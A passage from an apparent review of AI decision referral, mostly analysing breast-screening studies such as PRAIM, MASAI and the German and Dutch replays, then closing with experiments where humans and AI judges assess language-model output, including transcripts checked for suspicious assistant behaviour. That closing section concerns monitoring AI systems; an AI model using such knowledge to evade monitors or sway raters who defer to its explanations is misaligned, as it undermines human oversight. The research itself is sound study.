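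The same thing happens in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, where an AI gave its top score to 92.7% of 949 screen-detected cancers but only 40.0% of 305 interval cancers. If a top score counts as a hit, a study limited to screen-detected cancers would show 69 that the radiologists found and the AI missed, and none that the AI found and the radiologists missed. It would leave out the interval cancers, 122 with a top score and 183 without one.

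Leaving out interval cancers also makes the AI's false alarms look more common. Zeng and colleagues found higher false positive rates in studies that counted only screen-detected cancers. If the AI flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, these studies count the flag as a false positive.

Counting interval cancers removes much of this bias but introduces a smaller one in the AI's favour. The Danish studies count any flagged exam that was followed by a cancer as a hit for the AI, even if the AI had marked healthy tissue or the cancer had not yet begun to grow. In the British data from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, the AI marked at least one region in 28.3% of the exams that preceded an interval or next-round cancer and in 7.0% of the exams of women without cancer, so about a quarter of the apparent hits in the first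 group could be chance.

A bias against the AI also remains, because doctors did further tests only on the women whom radiologists had recalled. A slow-growing cancer that only the AI flagged may therefore count as a false alarm for years. This is one reason the AI compares better with the first reader in the last row of the Danish table.

### Cancers that one side caught and the other missed

Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for features that distinguish the cancers AI misses from those people miss. They ran Lunit's software on 1,829 exams that 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies at six European centres, and picked out cancers on which the AI and a human reader had disagreed. After exclusions, they had 15 cancers that the AI had missed and 11 that humans had missed. Fourteen radiologists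 then described each cancer online without knowing whether the AI or a human had missed it.

The cancers the AI missed were smaller than those humans missed, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm. They were also harder to see. The radiologists reported no visible lesion in 29% of their ratings of the AI's misses, compared with 16% for the human misses. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people tended to overlook a suspicious area altogether, whereas the AI tended to score the lesion too low, sometimes just below the cut-off.

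The sample was very different from screening. In each dataset, 15% to 42% of the exams showed cancer, and the radiologists recalled 38% to 60% of all exams on average. The cancers that radiologists miss when they recall about half the exams may not resemble those they miss in screening. Ten of the 11 human misses also came from a single centre, Padua, and van Winkel and colleagues could not explain why.

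Their definition of a miss is also loose. A cancer that the AI flagged counted as a human miss if even one radiologist passed it, no matter how many others recalled the woman. A cancer that the AI did not flag counted as an AI miss if even one radiologist recalled the woman. The data contained 421 cancers with an average of more than five readings per exam, so this rule should have produced many more disagreements than the 34 they started with. They may have applied a stricter rule than the one they describe.

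The paper concludes that the AI's misses were less often calcified, but the evidence for this is weak. The radiologists named calcifications as the lesion type in 42 of 154 ratings of human misses (27%) and 38 of 210 ratings of AI misses (18%), which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.396). The 154 ratings are 14 opinions on each of 11 cancers, so the gap of 9 percentage points amounts to one cancer. On a separate question, the radiologists more often saw no calcifications in the AI's misses (41% against 25%, p < 0.001). But that p-value comes from McNemar's test, which is meant for paired observations, and the two groups contained different cancers. The evidence for the size difference is stronger (p = 0.0014), although one radiologist made all the measurements and the test counted both views of each cancer.

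### Size, type, density and calcification in larger datasets

The Danish results seem to confirm the pattern for size. In Kühl and colleagues' data, the AI found 61.6% of invasive cancers up to 10 mm and the first reader found 69.4%. For those between 21 and 50 mm, the AI found 56.5% and the first reader 46.2%. Much of this pattern comes from the mix of screen-detected and interval cancers, as Elhakim and colleagues' figures for Transpara show. Each cell gives the first reader's result, then the AI's.

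| Size at diagnosis | Screen-detected | Interval | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm | 80%, 73% | 10%, 26% | 69%, 66% |
| 11–20 mm | 89%, 81% | 5%, 22% | 66%, 65% |
| 21–50 mm | 90%, 79% | 6%, 26% | 46%, 51% |

In all three size groups, the first reader did better on screen-detected cancers and the AI did better on interval cancers. The AI did better on the largest cancers overall because more than half of them were interval cancers, compared with 16% of the smallest. Interval cancers had up to two years to grow between the screening exam and the diagnosis, so a 30 mm tumour that both the AI and the first reader missed may have been much smaller on the screening image.

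That can't explain the result of van Winkel and colleagues, who measured the lesions on the screening images themselves. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a small study of 95 screen-detected cancers, the 8 that the AI missed were also smaller, averaging 10 mm, against 16 mm for the 15 that at least one human first reader missed. The difference in size is at best a tendency, though. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* shows a smooth oval mass of 3.7 cm that an AI gave a malignancy score below 1%, and an 8 mm cancer that the AI flagged on a mammogram that looked normal to the radiologist.

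The cancers that AI and radiologists find differ even less by type. Lobular cancers are hard to see because they often spread without forming a clear mass, and in Kühl and colleagues' data the AI found 119 of 228 and the first reader 118. The clearest difference by tumour biology was in cancers without oestrogen receptors, which tend to be aggressive. Transpara found 75 of 207 and the first reader 96. Lunit's software found 85 of 205 and the first reader 94, but that difference could easily be chance. A programme would therefore need to check for this weakness in the product it plans to use.

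Calcifications are often the only sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* summarises a review of 208 interval cancers in which calcifications were the feature that readers had most often misinterpreted. If AI were much better than people at judging calcifications, it should find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ. In the Danish data, Lunit's software found 167 of 207 cases and the first reader found 171, while Transpara found 179 of 211 and the first reader found 176. These figures give no sign that AI makes up for radiologists' errors with calcifications.

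Dense breast tissue makes tumours harder for people to see, and AI may be slightly better at finding them. In the South Korean screening data, the AI found 40 cancers in extremely dense breasts and the radiologists found 36. In van Winkel's cases, 8 of the 11 cancers that humans missed were in breasts the AI rated as dense, compared with 5 of the 15 that the AI missed. But in a Swedish study described by Zeng and colleagues, an AI missed seven cancers, six of them star-shaped masses in dense breasts. On this evidence, sending all dense-breast cases to the AI, or all of them to radiologists, would be a poor referral rule.

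### Were the missed cancers visible?

Better referral can catch a cancer that was visible on the image but overlooked, but not one that left no trace there. Radiologists try to tell the two apart by reviewing the earlier screening exams of women who later had an interval cancer.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 interval cancers from Norway. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Three radiologists, who knew where each cancer had later appeared, jointly judged how visible it had been on the screening exam. The researchers also ran Transpara, which marks suspicious spots on exams that score 8 to 10 out of 10, and checked whether its strongest mark covered the cancer. The counts for non-specific signs were calculated by subtracting the other counts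 from the totals.

| Visible in retrospect? | Cancers | AI marked the right site | AI marked a wrong site | Low score, no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Subtle | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-specific signs | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Nothing to justify a recall | 19 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 46 | 16 (35%) | 11 (24%) | 19 (41%) |

The AI gave low scores to most of the cancers that the radiologists couldn't see. Where it gave these cancers high scores, six of its seven marks were in the wrong place.

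Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) used a stricter review in a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. They added 90 normal exams to those of women with interval cancers and did not tell the three radiologists where any cancer was. Of the 119 cancers that also had AI scores, the radiologists would now have recalled 37 (31.1%), which the study calls potentially missed. The AI, iCAD's ProFound, gave 51.4% of these a score of 50 or more out of 100. It scored 13.4% of the other cancers that high, the same share that the study gives for women without breast cancer, so at that cut-off the score did not help detect the cancers that the radiologists couldn't see.

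The largest of these reviews, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, covers 429 interval cancers. Radiologists judged 169 of them (39%) visible in retrospect, though 113 of these showed only minimal signs. The AI gave its top score to 57% of the visible cancers and 18% of the others. The share counted as overlooked depends heavily on the method of review, and was only 12.9% in the British data of *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*. Hindsight tends to raise the figure, because a radiologist who knows where to look recognises signs that nobody would act on in a normal session.

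Invisible cancers also explain part of the high correlation. Suppose that 60% of the Danish interval cancers, about 335, left no visible trace and that both the first reader and the AI missed all of them. Without those cancers, shared misses fall from 507 to 172 and φ from 0.50 to about 0.24. The number of cancers found by only the AI or only the first reader doesn't change, so the possible gain from choosing between them stays the same. A φ of 0.50 therefore overstates how similar the AI and the radiologists are on visible cancers.

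#### A high score in the wrong place

A high AI score leads to a diagnosis only if someone finds the tumour. The AI may flag an exam because of a harmless cyst when there is a cancer elsewhere in the breast. A radiologist who sees the alert will look at the cyst and may rightly dismiss it. If the AI recalls the woman without asking a radiologist, the clinic will probably focus on the marked area and may send her home with a normal result. An accuracy study that checks only the score would count both cases as cancers found by the AI.

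The Swiss records show that even a recall can fail to find the cancer. Clinics had already done further tests, sometimes including a biopsy, on 15 of the 37 women with potentially missed cancers and found no cancer. Radiologists had also discussed 31 of the 119 exams at a consensus conference at the time. For these women, a referral rule that flagged the exam would have added little unless it also led to a better examination of the right spot.

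The share of interval cancers that AI marks in the right place varies widely between studies. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, radiologists reviewed 120 interval cancers for which an AI had given the ordinary mammogram its top score. The AI had marked the right place in 93 (78%). In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool for mammography*, which covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the AI located only 3 of 18 interval cancers and marked a different region in 7.

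In 37 of the 93 correctly marked cancers, the radiologists saw nothing that justified a recall, even though they knew the cancer was there. The AI may have detected patterns that people can't see, in which case sending those exams to a radiologist would lose that advantage. Some of the matches may also be luck, because a correct mark in either of the two standard views of each breast counted. Both views matched in 12 of the 25 correctly marked cancers with obvious or subtle but significant signs, compared with 14 of the 68 with weaker signs or none. Moshina and colleagues found that AI correctly marked only one of the 19 cancers with nothing to justify a recall.

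If a radiologist has to agree before a woman is recalled, the AI must mark the right place and the radiologist must be able to see something there. Ten of the 46 Norwegian tomosynthesis cancers (22%) met both conditions, as did 25 of the 120 with a top score on ordinary mammograms (21%). In the invented batch of 10,000 exams, which has 20 interval cancers, the 22% would mean about 4 more cancers found at screening. That estimate is optimistic because it counts every mark on exams scoring 8 or more. If Transpara spreads tomosynthesis exams as evenly over its ten scores as it did ordinary mammograms, about 3,000 of the 10,000 exams would score 8 or more, and radiologists would have to pick out the 4 cancers from all the other marks.

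## What has referral achieved in breast screening?

Leibig and colleagues first tested the German proposal for decision referral by running an AI on mammograms that radiologists had read years earlier without it. They then calculated what the results would have been if the AI had decided the exams it was confident about. Later studies had radiologists use parts of the scheme in their work, and in at least one, no radiologist read the exams that the AI rated low risk.

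### The German replay

The data cover about 1.2 million exams of 453,104 women at eight sites between 2007 and 2020. At six of the sites, the team trained the AI on data from most of the women, chose the cut-offs on a second group and tested them on a third, which had 1,670 cancers and 19,997 normal exams. They then repeated the test at the two sites not used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. Cancers are far more common in these test sets than in real screening, so the team weighted the exams to correct for this.

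Exams that score below the lower of the AI's two cut-offs reach the radiologist with a prefilled normal report. The radiologist reads all the others without seeing the AI's assessment, and the safety net covers those above the upper cut-off. In the main setting, 3% of the cancers in the tuning data scored below the lower cut-off, and 2% of the normal exams scored above the upper cut-off. The table gives the results at the two new sites.

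| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, many cleared and few warnings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, few cleared and many warnings | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

Clearing exams can only lower a reader's sensitivity and raise their specificity, because the reader cannot find a cancer or raise a false alarm in an exam the AI has cleared. The safety net's warnings have the opposite effect, raising sensitivity and lowering specificity. The main setting improves both measures because the warnings lead to more additional cancer detections than clearing prevents, and clearing prevents more false alarms than the warnings cause. In a batch of 10,000 exams with 60 screen-detected cancers, it would help one reader find one or two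 more cancers and send about 100 fewer healthy women's exams to the consensus meeting. With the setting in the bottom row, the reader would find nearly 4 more cancers but send about 240 more healthy women's exams to the meeting.

The gain from referral also held up better at the new sites than the accuracy of the AI alone. Leibig and colleagues had set the AI's single cut-off to match the radiologists' sensitivity on the tuning data, but at the new sites the AI's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than theirs. The referral scheme still beat the radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity with its cut-offs unchanged.

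Leibig and colleagues attribute the gain to the AI's accuracy on the exams it was confident about. They measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the new sites, the AI's AUC was 0.951 on all exams and 0.982 on those it was confident about. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing the exams with middling scores leaves those the AI separates most easily. But the AI also did better than the radiologists on the exams it was confident about, which is what matters for referral.

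At the new sites, the scheme raised sensitivity by 4.9 points for cancers confined to the ducts and by 2.5 points for invasive ones. The gain was also larger for calcifications (4.4 points) than for masses (1.9 points). By contrast, there was no sign in the Danish data, which came from two other products, that AI makes up for radiologists' errors with calcifications.

#### What a replay leaves out

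The data contain only screen-detected cancers, so the other radiologist had already found every extra cancer that the safety net caught. The replay therefore can't show an improvement over two readers.

Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the scheme, which would save more than half of all readings. This would also change the risk, because no radiologist would look at the exams the AI clears if both readers accepted the prefilled reports. When only one reader uses the scheme, a second radiologist still looks at each of those exams. Leibig and colleagues write that research on the two-reader version should include interval cancers.

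The replay also assumes that radiologists accept every prefilled report and every warning. In practice, they could correct the AI's errors, which Leibig and colleagues argue can only improve the results, but they could also dismiss a correct warning. The replay cannot show how often they would dismiss one.

Vara, the Berlin company that develops the AI, funded the study and helped collect and analyse the data and prepare the paper. Four of the six authors list Vara as an affiliation. Authors not employed by Vara controlled the data and made the final decision to publish. The team has released the evaluation code and the data behind the figures, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the model, which is part of a commercial product.

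### Certain and uncertain exams in Utrecht

The Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom compared referral with double reading, which is a harder test. It also replayed past exams, using 41,469 from 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, with 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers. According to RSNA, the team divided the women into two equal groups, set the cut-offs on one and tested them on the other.

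In the scheme described in *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, the AI looks for suspicious regions, classifies each one, and combines the results into an exam score from 1 to 100. It also estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a cut-off, two radiologists read the exam whatever its score; otherwise, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled or gets a normal result. The team tried eight measures of uncertainty, some calculated by running the network many times with random parts switched off. The best was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region, and measures that were simpler to compute did at least as well as the more elaborate ones.

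The AI was certain about 38.1% of exams, and the scheme came close to double reading on detection and recall. RSNA gives the scheme's recall rate as both 23.7 and 23.6 per 1,000, a difference of only about two women in a test group of some 20,700 exams.

The detection rates are harder to reconcile with the rest of the data. The 332 screen-detected cancers amount to 8.0 per 1,000 exams, but RSNA reports 6.7 for double reading and does not explain the difference. The comparison still holds if the team calculated both reported rates in the same way, but they can't be reliably compared with those of other programmes.

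#### Why this is saved work

Verboom's team chose the cut-offs to send as few exams as possible to radiologists without lowering detection or raising recall compared with double reading. A scheme tuned this way will tend to perform about as well as double reading, because it gives up any extra accuracy to reduce the number of readings.

The scheme clearly beat the AI alone. Any gain over the AI had to come from the referred exams, where the radiologists did better. To find about as many cancers as double reading, the AI alone would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice the scheme's rate. At the radiologists' specificity of about 98%, the AI found only about 62% of the cancers, according to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications*.

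Referring uncertain exams to radiologists can beat radiologists alone only if the AI does better than they do on the exams it decides by itself. At the same specificity, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers in these exams and double reading found 88.9%. RSNA's rates imply fewer than 80 cancers in this group, so the gap is about three cancers and could easily be chance. But there is no sign that the AI did better than the radiologists on these exams.

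The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the certain exams and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, so the uncertainty measure separates exams that the AI handles well from those it doesn't. As in the German study, these figures measure only the AI's performance. The radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams, as Verboom told Allegretto, but referral still made sense there because their lead over the AI was larger than on the certain ones.

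Double reading had found only one cancer that the scheme would have missed because of a confident AI decision. It was an early cancer, visible as calcifications. One radiologist had scored the exam as normal and the other as suspicious, and the woman was recalled only after arbitration.

Verboom's team also tried a simpler scheme that ignored uncertainty and sent only the exams with the highest scores to radiologists. To keep detection and recall at the level of double reading, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of all exams. This is probably because a scheme that only clears exams can't make up for a cancer it misses, so few exams can be automated when detection must stay as high. A programme that accepted a few missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms could automate far more.

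#### Recalls without a radiologist

In this scheme, the AI alone would make 19% of the recalls, about 4 or 5 per 1,000 exams. Most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the exams the AI flags for recall. This would add little work, raising the share of exams they read from 61.9% to roughly 62.4%. But radiologists might miss some cancers by dismissing correct recalls.

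The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so most of the automated decisions would be about other women. All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the team did not measure reading time. The summary of the study describes the AI as noncommercial, but Allegretto attributes it to the company ScreenPoint Medical. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the next step is a prospective study of 84,000 women.

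### PRAIM: the safety net in use

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was prospective, meaning that it followed women whose care depended on the scheme. It used a later version of Vara's software at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Leibig and his colleague Stefan Bunk co-wrote both papers, and Vara is again among the affiliations.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported viewer, and the control group of 201,079 women for whom neither did. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and triggered the safety net on 1.5%. A "normal" tag was a suggestion, since radiologists still read every exam and only they could recall a woman.

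After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### How much depends on the adjustment

Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the AI's tag in their worklist before choosing. Some read the exams tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features such as synchronised zoom. Exams tagged as normal therefore made up a larger share of the AI group (59.4%) than of the comparison group (53.3%). When the team learned of this during the study, they replaced their original analysis with one that adjusts for the tag and the radiologists who read the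 exam.

The adjustment changes both results substantially. Before it, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only about 8%. Recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, about 16% higher in the AI group, whereas after the adjustment it was slightly lower. The surplus of tagged exams can't explain this reversal, since it should have made the AI group's unadjusted recall rate look too low. A more likely reason is that radiologists who recalled many women also used the AI viewer more.

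Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways. Adjusting for each radiologist separately gave a similar result, with detection up 19.0% and recall down 1.5%. When they replaced the AI with a sham intervention that should have had no effect, detection differed by 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring about the increase in detection, but the claim about recall still depends on the statistical model more than one would like.

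#### What radiologists did with the warnings

PRAIM also shows how radiologists respond to the safety net, which the replay could not. In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 exams as highly suspicious and showed a warning for the 2,233 that a radiologist had judged normal. The radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, or 48%. The consensus meeting then recalled 541 of these women, 204 of whom had cancer.

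No one yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject more than half of the warnings, because rejected warnings led to no further tests. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women whose warnings were rejected for two to three years. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted warning had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, since another radiologist also read each exam and might have flagged some of the same women. In the replay, the second reader had found every cancer that the safety net caught. If all 204 were extra, they would have raised the number of cancers found in the AI group by about 14%. This is close to the adjusted estimate of 17.6%, so the safety net could account for most of the gain. The 14% figure is a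 useful check because it doesn't depend on how well the two groups match.

More than half of the extra cancers detected were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would later have become invasive, so finding them early may prevent serious disease, but others would never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so its results can't show how many of the extra cases were of each kind.

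#### If nobody had read the tagged exams

Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose exams the software had tagged as normal. Of these women, 82 needed a biopsy and 20 had cancer. If the programme had cleared every tagged exam without a recall, it would have missed those 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a false alarm, or about 94 false alarms for each missed cancer. In the control group, the same calculation gives 25 missed cancers and 1,137 fewer false alarms, or about 45 per missed cancer. Clearing the tagged exams is therefore an improvement only for someone who would accept one more missed cancer to spare that many women a needless recall.

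Eisemann and colleagues calculated what the whole study's results would be if all tagged exams were cleared and the rest were read as before. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, recall would be 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have 56.7% fewer exams to read. This simulated scheme is much closer to decision referral than the one used in the study. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams the same way if they no longer had the easy ones. It also can't show complementarity, because it has no AI-alone result for comparison.

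Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams in the AI group (20 cancers) and 0.23 in the control group (25 cancers). The tag may have made them less watchful, but they recalled slightly more women from the tagged exams in the AI group, which doesn't fit that explanation. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged exam may also have moved it to the other viewer, which would have put it in the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could also be due to chance.

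### MASAI: fewer readers for most exams

MASAI, the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, avoids PRAIM's selection problem because it was randomized. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. At least one radiologist read every exam, so the AI never decided a case on its own.

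Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial found 29% more cancers with AI and that the workload for reading exams fell by 44%. That is roughly the saving expected if a tenth of exams scored 10 and went to two readers. Eisemann and colleagues cite an early analysis in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. In the final results, specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

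The AI group's lower rate of interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), though AusDoc's headline presents it as a 12% cut. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers barely changes. Most of the extra cancers would probably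 have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding them early may still help many of these women, but higher sensitivity doesn't show that it does.

MASAI can't separate the effect of sorting the exams from the effect of marking suspicious spots. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of the AI's marks, or because they took more care with exams that had high scores. Most exams had only one human reader, yet interval cancers did not increase by more than the trial's margin, which is the most relevant result for referral. MASAI did not test removing the last human reader, which is a bigger step.

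Two other prospective studies summarised by Eisemann and colleagues also had a human read every exam. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Compared with double reading, this found 4% more cancers (95% interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. The radiologist could still flag any exam that the AI considered normal, which gave a chance to catch cancers the AI missed. The other study added an AI as a third reader, which could send exams to arbitration after both radiologists had finished. This found additional cancers, but both radiologists still had to read every exam.

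### When nobody reads the low-risk exams

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in *Nature Medicine* of a partly automated workflow. No human read the exams that the AI classified as low risk, and radiologists read only about a third of all exams. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly 15%, while the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

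Clearing an exam never finds a cancer, so the extra cancers must have come from the third of exams that radiologists still read. Radiologists may recall patients more readily when they know that the AI has already removed the low-risk exams. They may also have had more time for each exam, or help from the AI in finding suspicious spots. The replays assume that radiologists read referred exams as they would in the full batch. This result suggests that the assumption can be wrong, and that replays can underestimate how well the scheme performs.

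In the invented batch, double reading recalled 300 women and found 60 cancers. Raising both numbers by 15% gives 345 recalls and 69 cancers, so the programme would find 9 more cancers but also produce 36 more false alarms, or 4 for each extra cancer. Few people would consider that a bad trade-off. PRAIM's simulated scheme, by contrast, reduced false alarms by clearing tagged exams.

If nobody reads the exams that the AI clears, a trial needs the interval cancer rate as well as the detection rate to show whether clearing them was safe. A cancer among those exams appears only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screening. In PRAIM, radiologists read every exam and found 45 cancers among the 262,055 that the AI had tagged as normal, about 1 in 5,800. This suggests that the number missed could be small, but another AI with other cut-offs may miss more, particularly if it clears two-thirds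 of exams instead of 57%.

### Which results test referral itself

The table gives the German replay's changes in percentage points of sensitivity and specificity, measured before the consensus meeting. Its other percentages are relative changes, except where it gives two rates. The last column shows whether at least one radiologist would look at every exam.

| Scheme | Comparator | Change in detection | Change in recall | Work saved | Human on every exam? |
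|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German replay, main setting | One radiologist | Sensitivity +2.6 points | Specificity +1.0 point | 63% of one reader's exams | Only if the second reader doesn't use it |
| Dutch replay | Double reading | 6.6 vs 6.7 per 1,000 | 23.6 or 23.7 vs 23.9 per 1,000 | 38% of exams | No |
| PRAIM as carried out | Double reading | +17.6% | −2.5% | Not measured against controls | Yes |
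| PRAIM, tagged exams cleared (simulated) | Double reading | +16.7% | −15.0% | 56.7% of exams | No |
| MASAI | Double reading | +29% | 2.2% vs 2.0% (early analysis) | 44% of reading workload | Yes |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Double reading | +4% | −4% | One of two first readings | Yes |
| Low-risk exams unread (*Nature Medicine*) | Screening without the AI strategy | +15% | Nearly +15% | About two-thirds of exams | No |

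The German and Dutch replays and the simulated version of PRAIM test referral without using it in patients' care. The *Nature Medicine* study tests half of referral, letting AI clear exams, on real patients. The actual PRAIM study and MASAI provide the strongest evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancers, but they test AI that gives advice or sorts exams while people make the decisions.

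The PRAIM and MASAI results also compare AI-supported reading only with double reading, so they can't show whether the combination beat the AI alone. CoDoC's English test is the only replay described so far in which referral beat both the AI alone and full double reading on sensitivity and specificity. Its sensitivity was less than one percentage point higher than that of double reading.

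## Does referral work when people check the answers of language models?

Researchers have also tested referral outside medicine, in judging what language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) write and do. Developers use these judgements to train their models and to catch harmful behaviour. They increasingly let one AI judge another's output, so they need to work out when a person should decide instead.

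In these experiments, people and an AI judge the same items separately. An item might be a sentence to fact-check, a question to answer or a transcript of an AI assistant at work. The researchers then use a rule to choose whose judgement counts for each item, and compare the result with a reference answer. The AI usually judges each item several times. Its most common answer counts as its judgement, and its confidence is either the share of runs that agree or a number it states. The human judgement is usually a vote among three or more paid raters.

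Some of the rules compare the AI's confidence with the raters' confidence, so people have to judge every item. These rules can raise accuracy, but they save no work and are not strictly decision referral. The studies also report plain accuracy, which weights a missed case of harmful behaviour and a false accusation equally.

### A gain in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested referral on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Skilled raters had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated these labels as correct. The AI judge split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and then gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The human reviewers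 were 475 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, who did their own research and gave each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI 87.7%. The rule used the human vote whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. This sent 280 sentences (15%) to people and raised accuracy to 89.3%. The vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, which accounts for the whole gain over the AI alone.

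This is complementarity, with a panel of raters as the human side. The gain of 1.6 percentage points over the AI is statistically significant (p = 0.012). It may be slightly too high, because the team chose the cut-off of 0.62, one of the best, using the same sentences it tested on. Referral also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs.

The team then tried nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. On referred sentences where the AI's verdict was right, this raised the accuracy of individual raters from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy hardly changed (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided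 raters when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

When raters saw the evidence, referral reached 91.3% accuracy, 3.6 points more than the AI alone. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and referral to unaided raters reached 90.3%, still more than the AI alone. By then the evidence no longer helped, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who got no help.

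### Nine kinds of question

People may be unusually good at checking facts on the web. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried referral on nine datasets with 1,886 items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The tasks included questions about long stories and graduate-level science, logic puzzles, and facts to look up. In three of the datasets, the judge read a conversation or a record of an AI assistant's work and decided whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

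The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered each item 20 times. The 420 human raters came from a Prolific pool with experience in evaluating AI. They were not experts in the subjects, but they could use the internet. The team left out one dataset on which the AI scored 98.3%. They set the cut-offs on 634 of the remaining items and tested the rules on the other 952.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human vote on 49.9%. The best referral rules reached 69.3%, or 660 right answers compared with 656 for the AI alone. Three of the four extra right answers came from a single dataset of questions that require a web search. These rules left 93% to 99% of the items to the AI.

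A difference of four items could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their test had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of this size. At the usual 5% significance level, a test produces a false positive 5% of the time when no difference exists, so this one was barely more likely to find a small gain than to find one by mistake. The choice of raters also matters. The human vote was right on 44% of the graduate-level science questions and 13% of a set of very hard academic problems. Specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes on these questions.

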